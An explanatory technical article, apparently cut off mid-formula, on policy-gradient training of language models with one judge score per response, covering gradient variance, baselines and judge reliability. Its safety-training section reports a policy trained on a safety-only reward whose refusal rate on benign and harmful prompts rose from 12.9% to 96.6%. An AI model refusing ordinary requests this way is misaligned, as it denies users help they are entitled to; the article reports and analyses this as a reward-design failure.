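# Training language models with one judge score per response: gradient variance, credit assignment and judge reliability

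## One reward for a whole response

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard ways to change how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text. The model writes an answer to a prompt, something scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score a sum by checking the result, or a piece of code by running tests. No program can check in this way whether advice about medication is safe or whether a refusal was warranted, so developers use a second model, which reads the answer and returns a number.

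The model being trained is the *policy*. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over text, built up one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. All the text it generates for one prompt is a *response*. The *judge*, which can be any scoring model, gives each response a single number, the *reward*. A response can easily run to five hundred tokens, but the reward doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it, and the judge sometimes makes mistakes.

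### One training step

Suppose the prompt asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The policy samples a first token from its distribution, then a second given the first, and so on until it produces a special token that ends the response. The judge reads the prompt and the finished response and returns a score, say 0.9. The training program then computes how to change each of the policy's parameters to make this response more likely. It multiplies these changes by 0.9 and by a small step size, then applies them.

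Real systems do this for many prompts at once, often with several responses to each, and average the results before updating the policy. They then sample new responses from the updated policy and repeat the process. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that a run usually lasts thousands or even millions of batches. Most setups that rely on a learned judge also keep a frozen copy of the starting model and use a KL penalty to discourage the policy from drifting away from it.

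### Where the update comes from

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. For a single prompt, training tries to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y),$$

where the sum runs over every possible response. The parameters enter only through $\pi_\theta$, since the judge's score for a given text does not depend on them. The gradient, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, is therefore

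$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This sum covers far too many responses to compute. Such sums are usually estimated by averaging a few samples, but that works only when the terms are weighted by probabilities. Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* of the accompanying course that $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution, so there is nothing to sample from.

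The log-derivative step gets round this. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting puts the missing probability back:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

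REINFORCE estimates the gradient of expected reward by sampling a response and multiplying its reward by its *log-probability gradient* (the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely). The estimate is correct on average. Differentiating the logarithm divides by the response's probability $\pi_\theta$, which corrects for how often each response is sampled. A response with a tenth of the probability turns up a tenth as often, but each appearance counts ten times as much. The method needs only the judge's score, not its gradient, so the judge can be a model on someone else's server or a person.

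The log-probability of a whole response is easy to get, because the policy writes token by token. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard form: the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and everything written before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

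$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The gradient of the left side is then the sum of the tokens' own gradients. There is a practical benefit too. Five hundred tokens at an average probability of 0.7 make a response with a probability below $10^{-77}$, and sums of logarithms handle such numbers without trouble.

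### One action or five hundred

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward. A language model fits this description in two ways. In the first, called a contextual bandit, the prompt is the state, the entire response is a single action, and the reward follows immediately. In the second, which Han and Hu set out formally, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The reward is then zero at every step except the last, when the model receives all of $R$.

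For plain REINFORCE it makes no difference which view one takes. The token-level rule multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by the total reward from that token onward. All the reward comes at the end, and language-model training normally does not discount later rewards, so this total is $R$ at every position:

$$\sum_t R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

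The two sides of the equation are equal for every sampled response, not just on average. The equation also shows that the method assigns credit uniformly, with the same multiplier for the comma in the second sentence and the dangerous instruction in the fifth.

More elaborate algorithms have to choose between treating a response as one action and treating each token as an action. Many systems generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and Han and Hu note that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Correcting for this mismatch requires weighting by a ratio of the probabilities. The ratio for a whole response is a product of hundreds of token ratios and can span several orders of magnitude. Token-by-token ratios vary less, but they give the gradient of a substitute objective instead of the expected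 reward. In conversations and tool use, other text also arrives between the model's turns. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, therefore keeps the bandit description for single-turn tasks and treats each turn of a longer exchange as an action in a sequence.

### What sits in the judge's chair

If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model declines with a short apology and then scolds the user for asking, different judges would score that response quite differently (the scores below are illustrative).

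A *reward model* learns from human comparisons, in which annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $r$ is the model's score, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the other, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so if our refusal scored 1.4, that number would mean nothing on its own. If a rival response scored 0, the estimated probability that a person prefers the refusal would be $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 80%.

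A *safety classifier* learns from texts with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and returns a probability. It might give the refusal a 0.98 probability of being safe, because it isn't trained to detect scolding. Some classifiers return only the label.

Developers can also get a score by prompting a general language model with a question or a rubric. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified rubric for requests that a model should refuse outright. A short apology with a statement of inability gets a 7, each bad quality, such as judgmental language, takes off one point, and any response that contains the forbidden content gets a 1. The scolding refusal gets a 6 under this rubric.

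The last kind of judge writes out its reasoning before it scores. For example, it might note that a response reveals no harmful information but insults a user who may have meant no harm, then give it 3 out of 5. Each score takes more compute because the judge has to write as well as read.

### Judges in safety training

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI broke their rubric into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains an apology" and "the response is judgmental", instead of asking the grader for a mark out of 7. They had found that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. They used the grader's probabilities for "yes" and "no" to get a number for each proposition. The reward was a weighted sum of such numbers plus the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The trained policy reached 97.1 on an F1 score that combines safety with usefulness,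 against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety judgments. A baseline trained for helpfulness alone reached 95.8, so the human safety data lowered the score on this measure. Mu and colleagues attributed their policy's higher score to a better balance between safety and usefulness, with far fewer refusals of harmless requests.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced at the end of 2024, uses a judge twice. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a reasoning model writes chains of thought and responses guided by the safety policy, and a reward model filters them to produce training examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning against a reward model often follows. For GPT-5, OpenAI also changed the goal of safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that teaching a model either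 to comply fully or to refuse works badly when the user's intent is unclear, as it often is in biology or computer security. The newer approach focuses on the safety of the output itself, and OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the goal as the most helpful answer that stays within safety constraints.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers that label text safe, controversial or unsafe. The team used a four-billion-parameter version to compute a safety reward for training Qwen3-4B, a policy of the same size. Their simplest reward was 1 if the classifier labelled both the policy's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

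The team tested the policy on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, using judges other than the classifier that had trained it. In the mode without visible reasoning, the share of responses that WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, rated safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, but the refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%. The reward measured only safety, and a refusal is always safe.

The team then switched to a hybrid reward, which is a second model's helpfulness score, capped at −10 if the classifier finds the response unsafe and at −5 if it finds a refusal. With this reward, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, below where it had started, while WildGuard still rated 98.1% of responses safe. A much larger Qwen model, used as a second test judge, rated 86.5% safe, up from 47.5% for the original model. The gap between the two judges is a reason not to take either percentage at face value.

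### How REINFORCE came back

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined the estimator for networks whose units produce random outputs. Every unit receives the same reward and changes each weight by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus an optional baseline, and the derivative of the log-probability of the unit's output. Williams proved that with a common learning rate the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. The paper also covers episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, as in the language-model case. This version learned especially slowly in early simulations, which did not surprise Williams because it spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times".

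Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, adds a *value model*, a second network that learns to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Each token then gets credit according to whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. A variant of PPO was used to train the early versions of ChatGPT, and PPO was the default for some years. It uses a lot of memory because it can need four large models loaded at once: the policy, its frozen copy, the judge and the value model.

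Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that most of this machinery solves a problem that language models do not have. Researchers had developed it for agents that start from random behaviour, where gradient estimates vary widely and one bad update can ruin the policy. A pretrained model, by contrast, puts nearly all the probability at each step on a few of its tens of thousands of tokens. A value model makes the gradient estimate steadier but biases it, because the value model's predictions are partly wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues thought this tradeoff was not worthwhile when the estimate is already fairly steady. In their tests, PPO did worse the more it relied on the value model's predictions, and removing the limit on update size did not hurt performance.

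They then compared the algorithms directly on summarization and dialogue, with models of about seven billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, used in place of human raters, preferred the trained model's response to the one in the dataset.

| Algorithm | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE, minus a running average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
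| REINFORCE, minus the mean reward of three other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The ordering is the same in all three columns, which is decent evidence that the simpler method performs no worse. The size of the gap on Llama is less convincing, because the PPO-trained model's responses averaged about 16 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE with a running average. That looks more like a failed PPO run than a fair measure of the algorithm. The responses were also short by current standards, as the models handled at most 512 tokens at a time.

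In practice, training has also mostly done without a value model. GRPO, now very common, has none and compares several responses to the same prompt. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also omits the value model, because it found no general way to make value models reliable. *SPPO* (2026) keeps one but treats the response as a single action, so it uses the value model for only one prediction per prompt, roughly how likely the policy is to solve it.

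### Noise and signal both go by the name of variance

Papers on this subject use "variance" for two quantities. *Gradient variance* is how much the estimated gradient changes from one sample of responses to the next. It is noise, so less is better. *Reward spread*, which papers usually call reward variance, is the variance of the rewards among responses to the same prompt. Training needs some of it, because there is nothing to learn if every response gets the same reward.

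The gradient estimate can be noisy even when the reward spread is zero. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to every response to a prompt. The true gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. Yet REINFORCE still samples a response, multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by 1 and takes a step. That step is entirely noise and makes the response more likely only because it was sampled.

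Ahmadian and colleagues count a small reward spread as a merit in a finished model, because the rare bad response is the one that matters for safety. During training, a small spread is a problem. If the policy answers a prompt safely 99% of the time, about 92% of batches of eight responses will contain no unsafe response to compare with the safe ones. To reduce this problem, the Qwen team sampled eight responses to every candidate prompt before training and discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe.

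## Why the gradient estimate is noisy

The REINFORCE estimate from one response of $T$ tokens is the reward times a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Most tokens in a response usually have little to do with its reward. If a response about household cleaners scores well because it warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, the update also makes its greeting and its bullet points more likely. These side effects cancel over many responses, because responses with other greetings score just as well, but a single response can have hundreds of them that don't cancel.

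Gradient variance is the average squared error of the gradient estimate, summed over all parameters: $V = \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2$, where $\hat g$ is the estimate and $g$ is the true gradient.

### A response of 101 coin flips

In a small example, a response has 101 tokens, and at each position the policy chooses between two tokens, A and B, independently of the other positions. The probability of A at position $t$ is $\sigma(\theta_t)$, where each position has its own parameter $\theta_t$. All parameters start at zero, so A and B are initially equally likely at every position. The judge's score depends only on the first token: 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. The first token could represent the decision to include a warning, and the other 100 could represent wording.

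The expected reward is $0.7 + 0.2\,\sigma(\theta_1)$. The slope of $\sigma$ at zero is 0.25, so the true gradient is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$ for the first parameter and 0 for the others. Its squared length is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.

The gradient of a token's log-probability is +0.5 if the policy chose A and −0.5 if it chose B. REINFORCE's estimate for the first parameter is therefore $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ half the time and $0.7 \times (-0.5) = -0.35$ the other half. The average is 0.05, the correct gradient, but each estimate is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

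On each of the other parameters the estimate is $\pm 0.45$ or $\pm 0.35$, with a sign that has nothing to do with the reward. The average is zero and the variance is the mean square:

$$\tfrac12\,(0.45^2 + 0.35^2) = 0.1625.$$

The total is $0.16 + 100 \times 0.1625 = 16.41$, so the typical error is about 4 units long, while the true gradient is 0.05 units long.

Averaging over $B$ responses divides the variance by $B$. Noise equals signal when $16.41/B = 0.0025$, which takes about 6,560 responses. If the response consisted of the first token alone, 64 would do. About 99% of the sampling effort goes into averaging away the effects of tokens that never touched the reward. (Much of this noise exists only because both rewards are large and positive, and subtracting a baseline removes most of it.)

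Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, call the ratio of variance to squared gradient length the *noise scale*, $\nu$. By their formula, the expected cosine of the angle between an unbiased gradient estimate and the true gradient is roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}$, where $B$ is the batch size. In the example, a batch of 6,560 gives a cosine of 0.71, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A batch of 128 gives 0.14, or about 82 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

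In the example, the random pushes on the other hundred parameters do no immediate harm because those parameters have no effect on the reward. But in a real network, all tokens share the same parameters, so a random push from the wording of one response can change what the policy does in other contexts.

### Growth with length

Each extra irrelevant token in the example adds 0.1625 to the variance. A response of 501 tokens would have a variance of 81.41 and need about 32,600 responses. Wei and colleagues give the general version of this linear growth, adapting a standard argument. It has three assumptions:

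- The policy whose gradient we want is also the policy that sampled the responses.
- The reward lies between 0 and 1 however long the response is.
- The average squared length of each token's log-probability gradient is at most some constant $C$, which doesn't depend on the length.

Then $V \le CT$.

Whatever text came before, $s_t$ averages to zero over the tokens that the policy might choose next, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Expanding the squared length of $\sum_t s_t$ gives $T$ squared terms $\lVert s_t \rVert^2$ and a cross term $2\, s_j \cdot s_t$ for every pair of tokens. If $j$ is the earlier token, $s_j is already fixed when the policy chooses token $t$, so the cross term also averages to zero. The mean squared length is therefore the mean of the sum of the squared terms, which is at most $CT$. Multiplying by $R^2$, which is at most 1, cannot raise this, and a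 variance is never larger than a mean square, so the variance is also at most $CT$. In the example $C = 0.25$, so the bound is 25.25. The actual variance of 16.41 is lower mainly because the rewards are below 1.

The tokens of a real response are far from independent, which can make the noise grow faster but does not have to. *COPC* (2026), which also allows for responses of random length, writes the variance of a response's gradient as the sum of the tokens' own variances plus a covariance for every pair of tokens. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, counts $T(T-1)/2$ pairs and puts the worst case at order $T^2$.

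Under the three assumptions above, that worst case cannot happen. The proof requires each token's gradient to average zero given the text before it, but it does not require the tokens to be independent. For example, if the second token always copies the first, its probability given the first is 1, so its log-probability gradient is zero and it adds no noise. The reward can still create positive covariances by being high exactly when the tokens' gradients align, but their total cannot exceed $CT$.

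Correlated tokens break the linear bound when the responses come from a different policy, such as a copy that is a few updates old, and nothing corrects for the difference. Suppose the older copy chose A with probability 0.6 and the current policy chooses it with probability 0.5. Each token's gradient then averages $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ instead of zero. If all 101 tokens share one parameter, these averages add up to 10.1, and the square of that sum grows with the square of the length. The bound also fails if the reward grows with length, or if the gradients keep getting larger at later tokens.

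Length is only a rough guide to noise, because $C$ is an upper bound and most tokens are well below it. A coin-flip token in the example has a mean squared gradient of 0.25. For a token that the policy chooses with 99% probability, it is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, about 25 times smaller. If the hundred irrelevant tokens were all this predictable, they would add 0.64 to the variance instead of 16.25, and about 320 responses would be enough. Ahmadian and colleagues had this concentration of probability in mind when they argued that pretrained models need less protection from noise. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that responses of the same length could differ widely in the total size of their tokens' gradients, and that the longer responses in a group could have the smaller totals.

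### Rewards that arrive along the way

Some systems can score parts of a response as the policy writes it, which makes it possible to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a judge gives the three sentences of a response 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. Plain REINFORCE multiplies every token's gradient by the total, 1.8. But a token in the third sentence cannot have affected the first two scores, which were fixed before the policy chose it. For that token those scores are constants, and multiplying a constant by a gradient that averages to zero adds only noise. A better multiplier is the *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from the token's own sentence onward, which is 1.8 for the first sentence, 0.9 for the second and 0.7 for the third.

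How much this reduces the noise depends on the rewards. Li, Xu and colleagues calculate that when every token receives its own reward with the same variance, the reward-to-go removes about half of the reward noise, averaged over the response. This doesn't change how the noise scales with $T$. If each token can receive up to a fixed reward, the total can grow in proportion to $T$, and Wei and colleagues' bound becomes order $T^3$, with one factor of $T$ from the summed gradients and two from the squared total reward.

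With one judge score at the end, the saving vanishes, because there are no past rewards to drop.

With rewards at each step, treating each token as a separate action gives a less noisy estimate than treating the whole response as one action. With a single final reward, the two estimates are identical, for the reason given earlier. Jang's note corrects Jang's earlier claim on a podcast that the token-by-token estimate is noisier because of "variance growing quadratically with length". The length of the response matters however the actions are defined. Jang explains that laboratories nonetheless score whole responses because helpfulness and correctness are often properties of the full text, and because rewards for single tokens are hard to define well.

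### Prompts, responses and the judge

All the noise in the example comes from sampling responses, because there is only one prompt and the judge always gives the same response the same score. Real training has two more sources of noise. A batch contains only some of the prompts that the policy should learn from, and different prompts call for different changes to the policy. The judge's scores may also be random, since a language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring can give the same response 3 out of 5 on one run and 4 on the next.

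Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the noise due to prompts from the rest. Adding a term for a random judge to their formula gives, for $n$ prompts, $m$ responses to each prompt and $k$ independent scores averaged for each response,

$$V_{\text{batch}} = \frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{nm} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{nmk}.$$

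The formula shows which sources of noise each remedy can reduce. The table assumes that the baseline depends only on the prompt and that each remedy changes one thing while everything else stays the same.

| Remedy | Choice of prompts | Sampling of responses | Randomness in the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts | less noise | less noise | less noise |
| More responses per prompt | no change | less noise | less noise |
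| A good baseline | no change | less noise | no change |
| Several scores per response | no change | no change | less noise |

A baseline cannot reduce the noise from prompts because it does not change each prompt's average gradient. It also cannot remove random error in the score of a single response. Averaging repeated scores reduces that error, but only if the judge is random. A reward model that computes its score directly returns the same number each time, so averaging cannot correct its mistakes. In the example, a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the judge's score would add only about 0.25 to the variance of 16.41, so repeated scoring would be a poor use of compute.

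In practice the budget fixes the number of responses, so more responses per prompt means fewer prompts. For a given baseline, the formula then gives the lowest variance with one response per prompt. Choi and colleagues checked this on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model by comparing one response to each of $B$ prompts with eight responses to each of $B/8$ prompts. They computed the baselines from separate responses so that both arrangements had equally good baselines. Eight responses per prompt consistently gave higher variance, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics. However, GRPO needs several responses per prompt to compute its baseline.

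The number of responses sampled can differ between prompts. With pass-or-fail rewards, a prompt's gradient variance depends on how often the policy succeeds at it. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes predicting each prompt's success rate before sampling, then choosing the number of responses per prompt that minimizes the variance of the batch's gradient. This reduces only the noise from sampling responses.

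### How noisy real gradients are

Measuring gradient variance directly requires a good estimate of the true gradient, which takes many samples. Wei and colleagues sampled about two million episodes for each reference gradient in two standard control tasks, a swinging pole (Pendulum) and a simulated running animal (HalfCheetah), using policies with only a few thousand parameters. With plain REINFORCE, the variance in HalfCheetah fit the linear bound well, rising about 40-fold when episodes went from 5 actions to 200. In Pendulum it rose about 85-fold, because the gradients of individual actions also became larger.

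The noise scale also depends on the size of the true gradient, and it changed less regularly with episode length. With the group's mean reward as a baseline, it rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum, where it had already reached 447 at 25 actions. Without a baseline, the noise scale at the start of Pendulum training was about 70,000 even for episodes of 5 actions.

The evidence for language models is less direct, but it points the same way. If noise dominates a batch's gradient, its length should shrink with the inverse square root of the batch size, whereas it should hardly change if signal dominates. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the gradient's length fell as the batch grew from 64 to 1,024 prompts, with a fitted exponent of −0.468, close to the −0.5 that pure noise would give. The largest batches no longer followed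 this pattern, as expected once the signal becomes noticeable.

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained language models, mainly one with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each update used 60 to 2,000 times fewer responses than the noise scale they measured. By Wei and colleagues' formula, such updates point at least 83 degrees away from the true gradient. Training still works because the signal accumulates over successive updates, while their errors point in different directions. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) compares the signal-to-noise ratios of this kind of training and fine-tuning on fixed example answers, and finds that fine-tuning is much less noisy.

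There is also some direct evidence that irrelevant tokens add noise to the gradient estimate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair programs and reported in *BOOSTAPR* that the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.42 to 1.83 when they concentrated the reward on the edited lines that seemed to matter.

### Runs that collapse

Noise in the gradient estimate should slow learning. In long runs, practitioners also see the policy improve for hundreds of updates before the gradient norm suddenly surges and performance collapses.

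Li, Xu and colleagues studied such collapses in two settings. In one, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model solved mathematics problems in a single response of up to 8,192 tokens. In the other, a seven-billion-parameter model could also write and run Python code over up to five turns. A rule, rather than a learned judge, checked the final answers. Each update used only responses from the current policy, with no KL penalty.

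Computing a separate gradient for every token would have cost too much, so they approximated its squared length from the policy's output probabilities:

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. They added this up over a response's tokens, multiplied it by the squared advantage and averaged over the batch. Subtracting the squared length of the batch's mean gradient and dividing by one less than the batch size then gave an estimate of the variance. This is a proxy. It assumes that a token's effect on the final layer of the network is proportional to its effect on all the parameters.

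In the single-response runs, the estimated variance of GRPO and similar methods climbed, the gradient surged and scores on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, collapsed. Training was even less stable in the tool-use runs, where most of the methods compared collapsed within about 100 updates. One method that filters out invalid responses lasted longer but eventually collapsed.

The timing alone proves little, because a surge in the gradient will raise almost any estimate of its variance. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the usual baseline with one designed to minimize the variance. The runs stayed stable, even with four responses per prompt instead of 16. Correcting for the mismatch between generation and training software, another suspected cause, helped with single responses but not with tool use. These results make noise a credible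 cause of the collapses, but they don't isolate it, because the new baseline also kept the mismatch small.

Noise may not explain every collapse. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues removed PPO's limit on update size and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Runs with batches of 512 and 4,096 responses both failed after 30,000 to 50,000 responses, although the larger-batch run had taken far fewer updates. Under this learning-rate rule, accumulated noise and accumulated steady drift both predict that result. Halving the learning rate should quadruple the number of responses before failure if noise is responsible, but only double it if drift is. Their fits favoured drift. However, these runs took eight updates on each set of responses, so most updates used slightly outdated data, which was not true of Li, Xu and colleagues' experiments. The two groups may well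 have been studying different failures.

A third account, *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025), derives a threshold for the step size below which training converges and above which performance collapses. The threshold depends on response length and the policy's success rate. Both usually change during training, so a step size that was safe at the start may not remain safe.

All of these experiments used rewards that a program can check. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute instability in training on learned reward models to the same cause, a single score spread over many tokens. They add that a reward model's score is uncertain, so splitting it too finely among the tokens can make training less stable.

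## Choosing a baseline, a group size and a normalization

Most of the noise in the coin-flip example comes from the size of the rewards. Both rewards, 0.9 and 0.7, are large and positive, so every update makes the whole sampled response more likely in proportion to its reward, although only the difference of 0.2 is informative. Subtracting a number near 0.8 from each reward keeps the difference and removes the common part. That number is the *baseline*, and the *advantage* is the reward after the subtraction and any rescaling.

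### Why subtraction is safe

The baseline $b$ may depend on the prompt, and it may even be random, but for a given prompt it must be independent of the sampled response $y$. Its contribution to the expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[b] \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}[b]\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[b]\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

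Independence lets us take $b$ outside the sum in the first step. The expected gradient is therefore the same for any $b$, and a bad choice only adds noise.

In the example, the squared length of a response's log-probability gradient is always $101 \times 0.25 = 25.25$, and the rewards have mean 0.8 and variance 0.01. With a constant baseline, the gradient variance is

$$V(b) = 25.25\,\big[0.01 + (b - 0.8)^2\big] - 0.0025.$$

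Without a baseline, this gives 16.41, as before. With $b = 0.8$ it gives 0.25, so about 100 responses are enough instead of 6,560. The error on the first parameter disappears because token A now contributes $0.1 \times 0.5$ and token B contributes $(-0.1) \times (-0.5)$, both of which equal the true gradient of 0.05. The 0.25 comes entirely from the hundred irrelevant tokens. A baseline of 1.6 would produce the same amount of noise as using no baseline.

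Nobody knows the 0.8 in advance, so practical methods have to estimate it. In *V0.5*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) bound the extra gradient variance caused by errors in this estimate. It is at most the baseline's mean squared error times the average squared length of the log-probability gradient, plus a term for systematic bias. They stress that this length is enormous for a model with billions of parameters. The same length also multiplies the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline, so the importance of the baseline's error depends on its size relative to the reward spread.

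### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The simplest estimate comes from sampling a *group* of $G$ responses to one prompt. The leave-one-out baseline for response $i$ is the mean reward of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

The policy samples the responses independently, so $b_i$ meets the condition of the proof. This method, usually called RLOO, performed best in Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison. It needs at least two responses per prompt, and its weakness is that an average of a few rewards is noisy. In the example, a formula from Han and Hu gives a variance of $0.25 + 0.255/(G-1)$ per response.

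| Baseline in the example | Variance per response | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.41 | 6,560 |
| Leave-one-out, group of 2 | 0.505 | 202 |
| Leave-one-out, group of 4 | 0.335 | 134 |
| Leave-one-out, group of 8 | 0.286 | 115 |
| Leave-one-out, group of 16 | 0.267 | 107 |
| Exact mean, 0.8 | 0.25 | 100 |

A group of eight has about 14.6% more noise per response than the exact baseline. Even a group of two removes 97% of the original variance. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, as groups grow, the gradient estimate becomes as accurate as that of an algorithm with access to each prompt's true expected reward.

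GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, which includes the response's own reward and so breaks the independence condition. The damage is slight, because

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

With groups of eight, every advantage is 7/8 of its leave-one-out value, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates for the difference. This works only if all groups are the same size. The gradient is scaled by 1/2 for a prompt with two responses and by 15/16 for a prompt with sixteen, so a system that varies the group size should use the leave-one-out form or correct for this factor.

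ReMax, another method without a value model, uses the reward of the *greedy* response as its baseline. This response comes from taking the most probable token at every step. The prompt and the policy determine it, so the baseline is independent of the sampled responses. ReMax requires one extra response and one extra call to the judge per prompt, and the greedy response may score far from the average. In the example, its reward would be 0.9 or 0.7, depending on how the program breaks the initial tie. Either way the variance would be 0.50, twice the variance with the exact mean as the baseline.

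### Predicting the baseline

A baseline can also come from a prediction, which avoids the need for a group. How accurate does the prediction have to be? Han and Hu derive the exact condition. If the reward is unrelated to the size of the response's gradient, a fixed baseline beats the leave-one-out mean when it lies within roughly

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

of the true mean. Against a group of eight, the margin is only 0.038 in the example. For a pass-or-fail reward and a policy that passes half the time, it is 0.19, so even a rough prediction of the success rate would do better than averaging seven other responses.

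A learned value model $v_\phi(x)$ makes this prediction from the prompt. Versions that read partial responses are also used to divide credit among tokens. Choi and colleagues estimate that a value model as large as the policy roughly doubles memory use and the compute needed for optimization. Its predictions also have to stay accurate as the policy changes at every update.

Their method, POISE, replaces the value model with a linear regression. Its inputs are values the policy already computes, namely its internal activations near the end of the prompt and of the reasoning, and its uncertainty about the tokens it produced. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, and the regression uses the activations from one to compute the baseline for the other, so a response's baseline doesn't depend on that response. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo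 model, POISE outperformed DAPO, a variant of GRPO, at equal compute and with lower gradient variance. The regression was often at least as accurate as a separate value model.

Zhang and colleagues take a different route and use a frozen value model that never trains alongside the policy. It predicts the success rate of any policy from examples of what that policy gets right and wrong. Their baseline is

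$$\hat b = w\,\bar R + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{\hat\Delta^2}{\hat\Delta^2 + 1/G}, \qquad \hat\Delta^2 = \max\!\big(0,\ (\bar R - V)^2 - 1/G\big),$$

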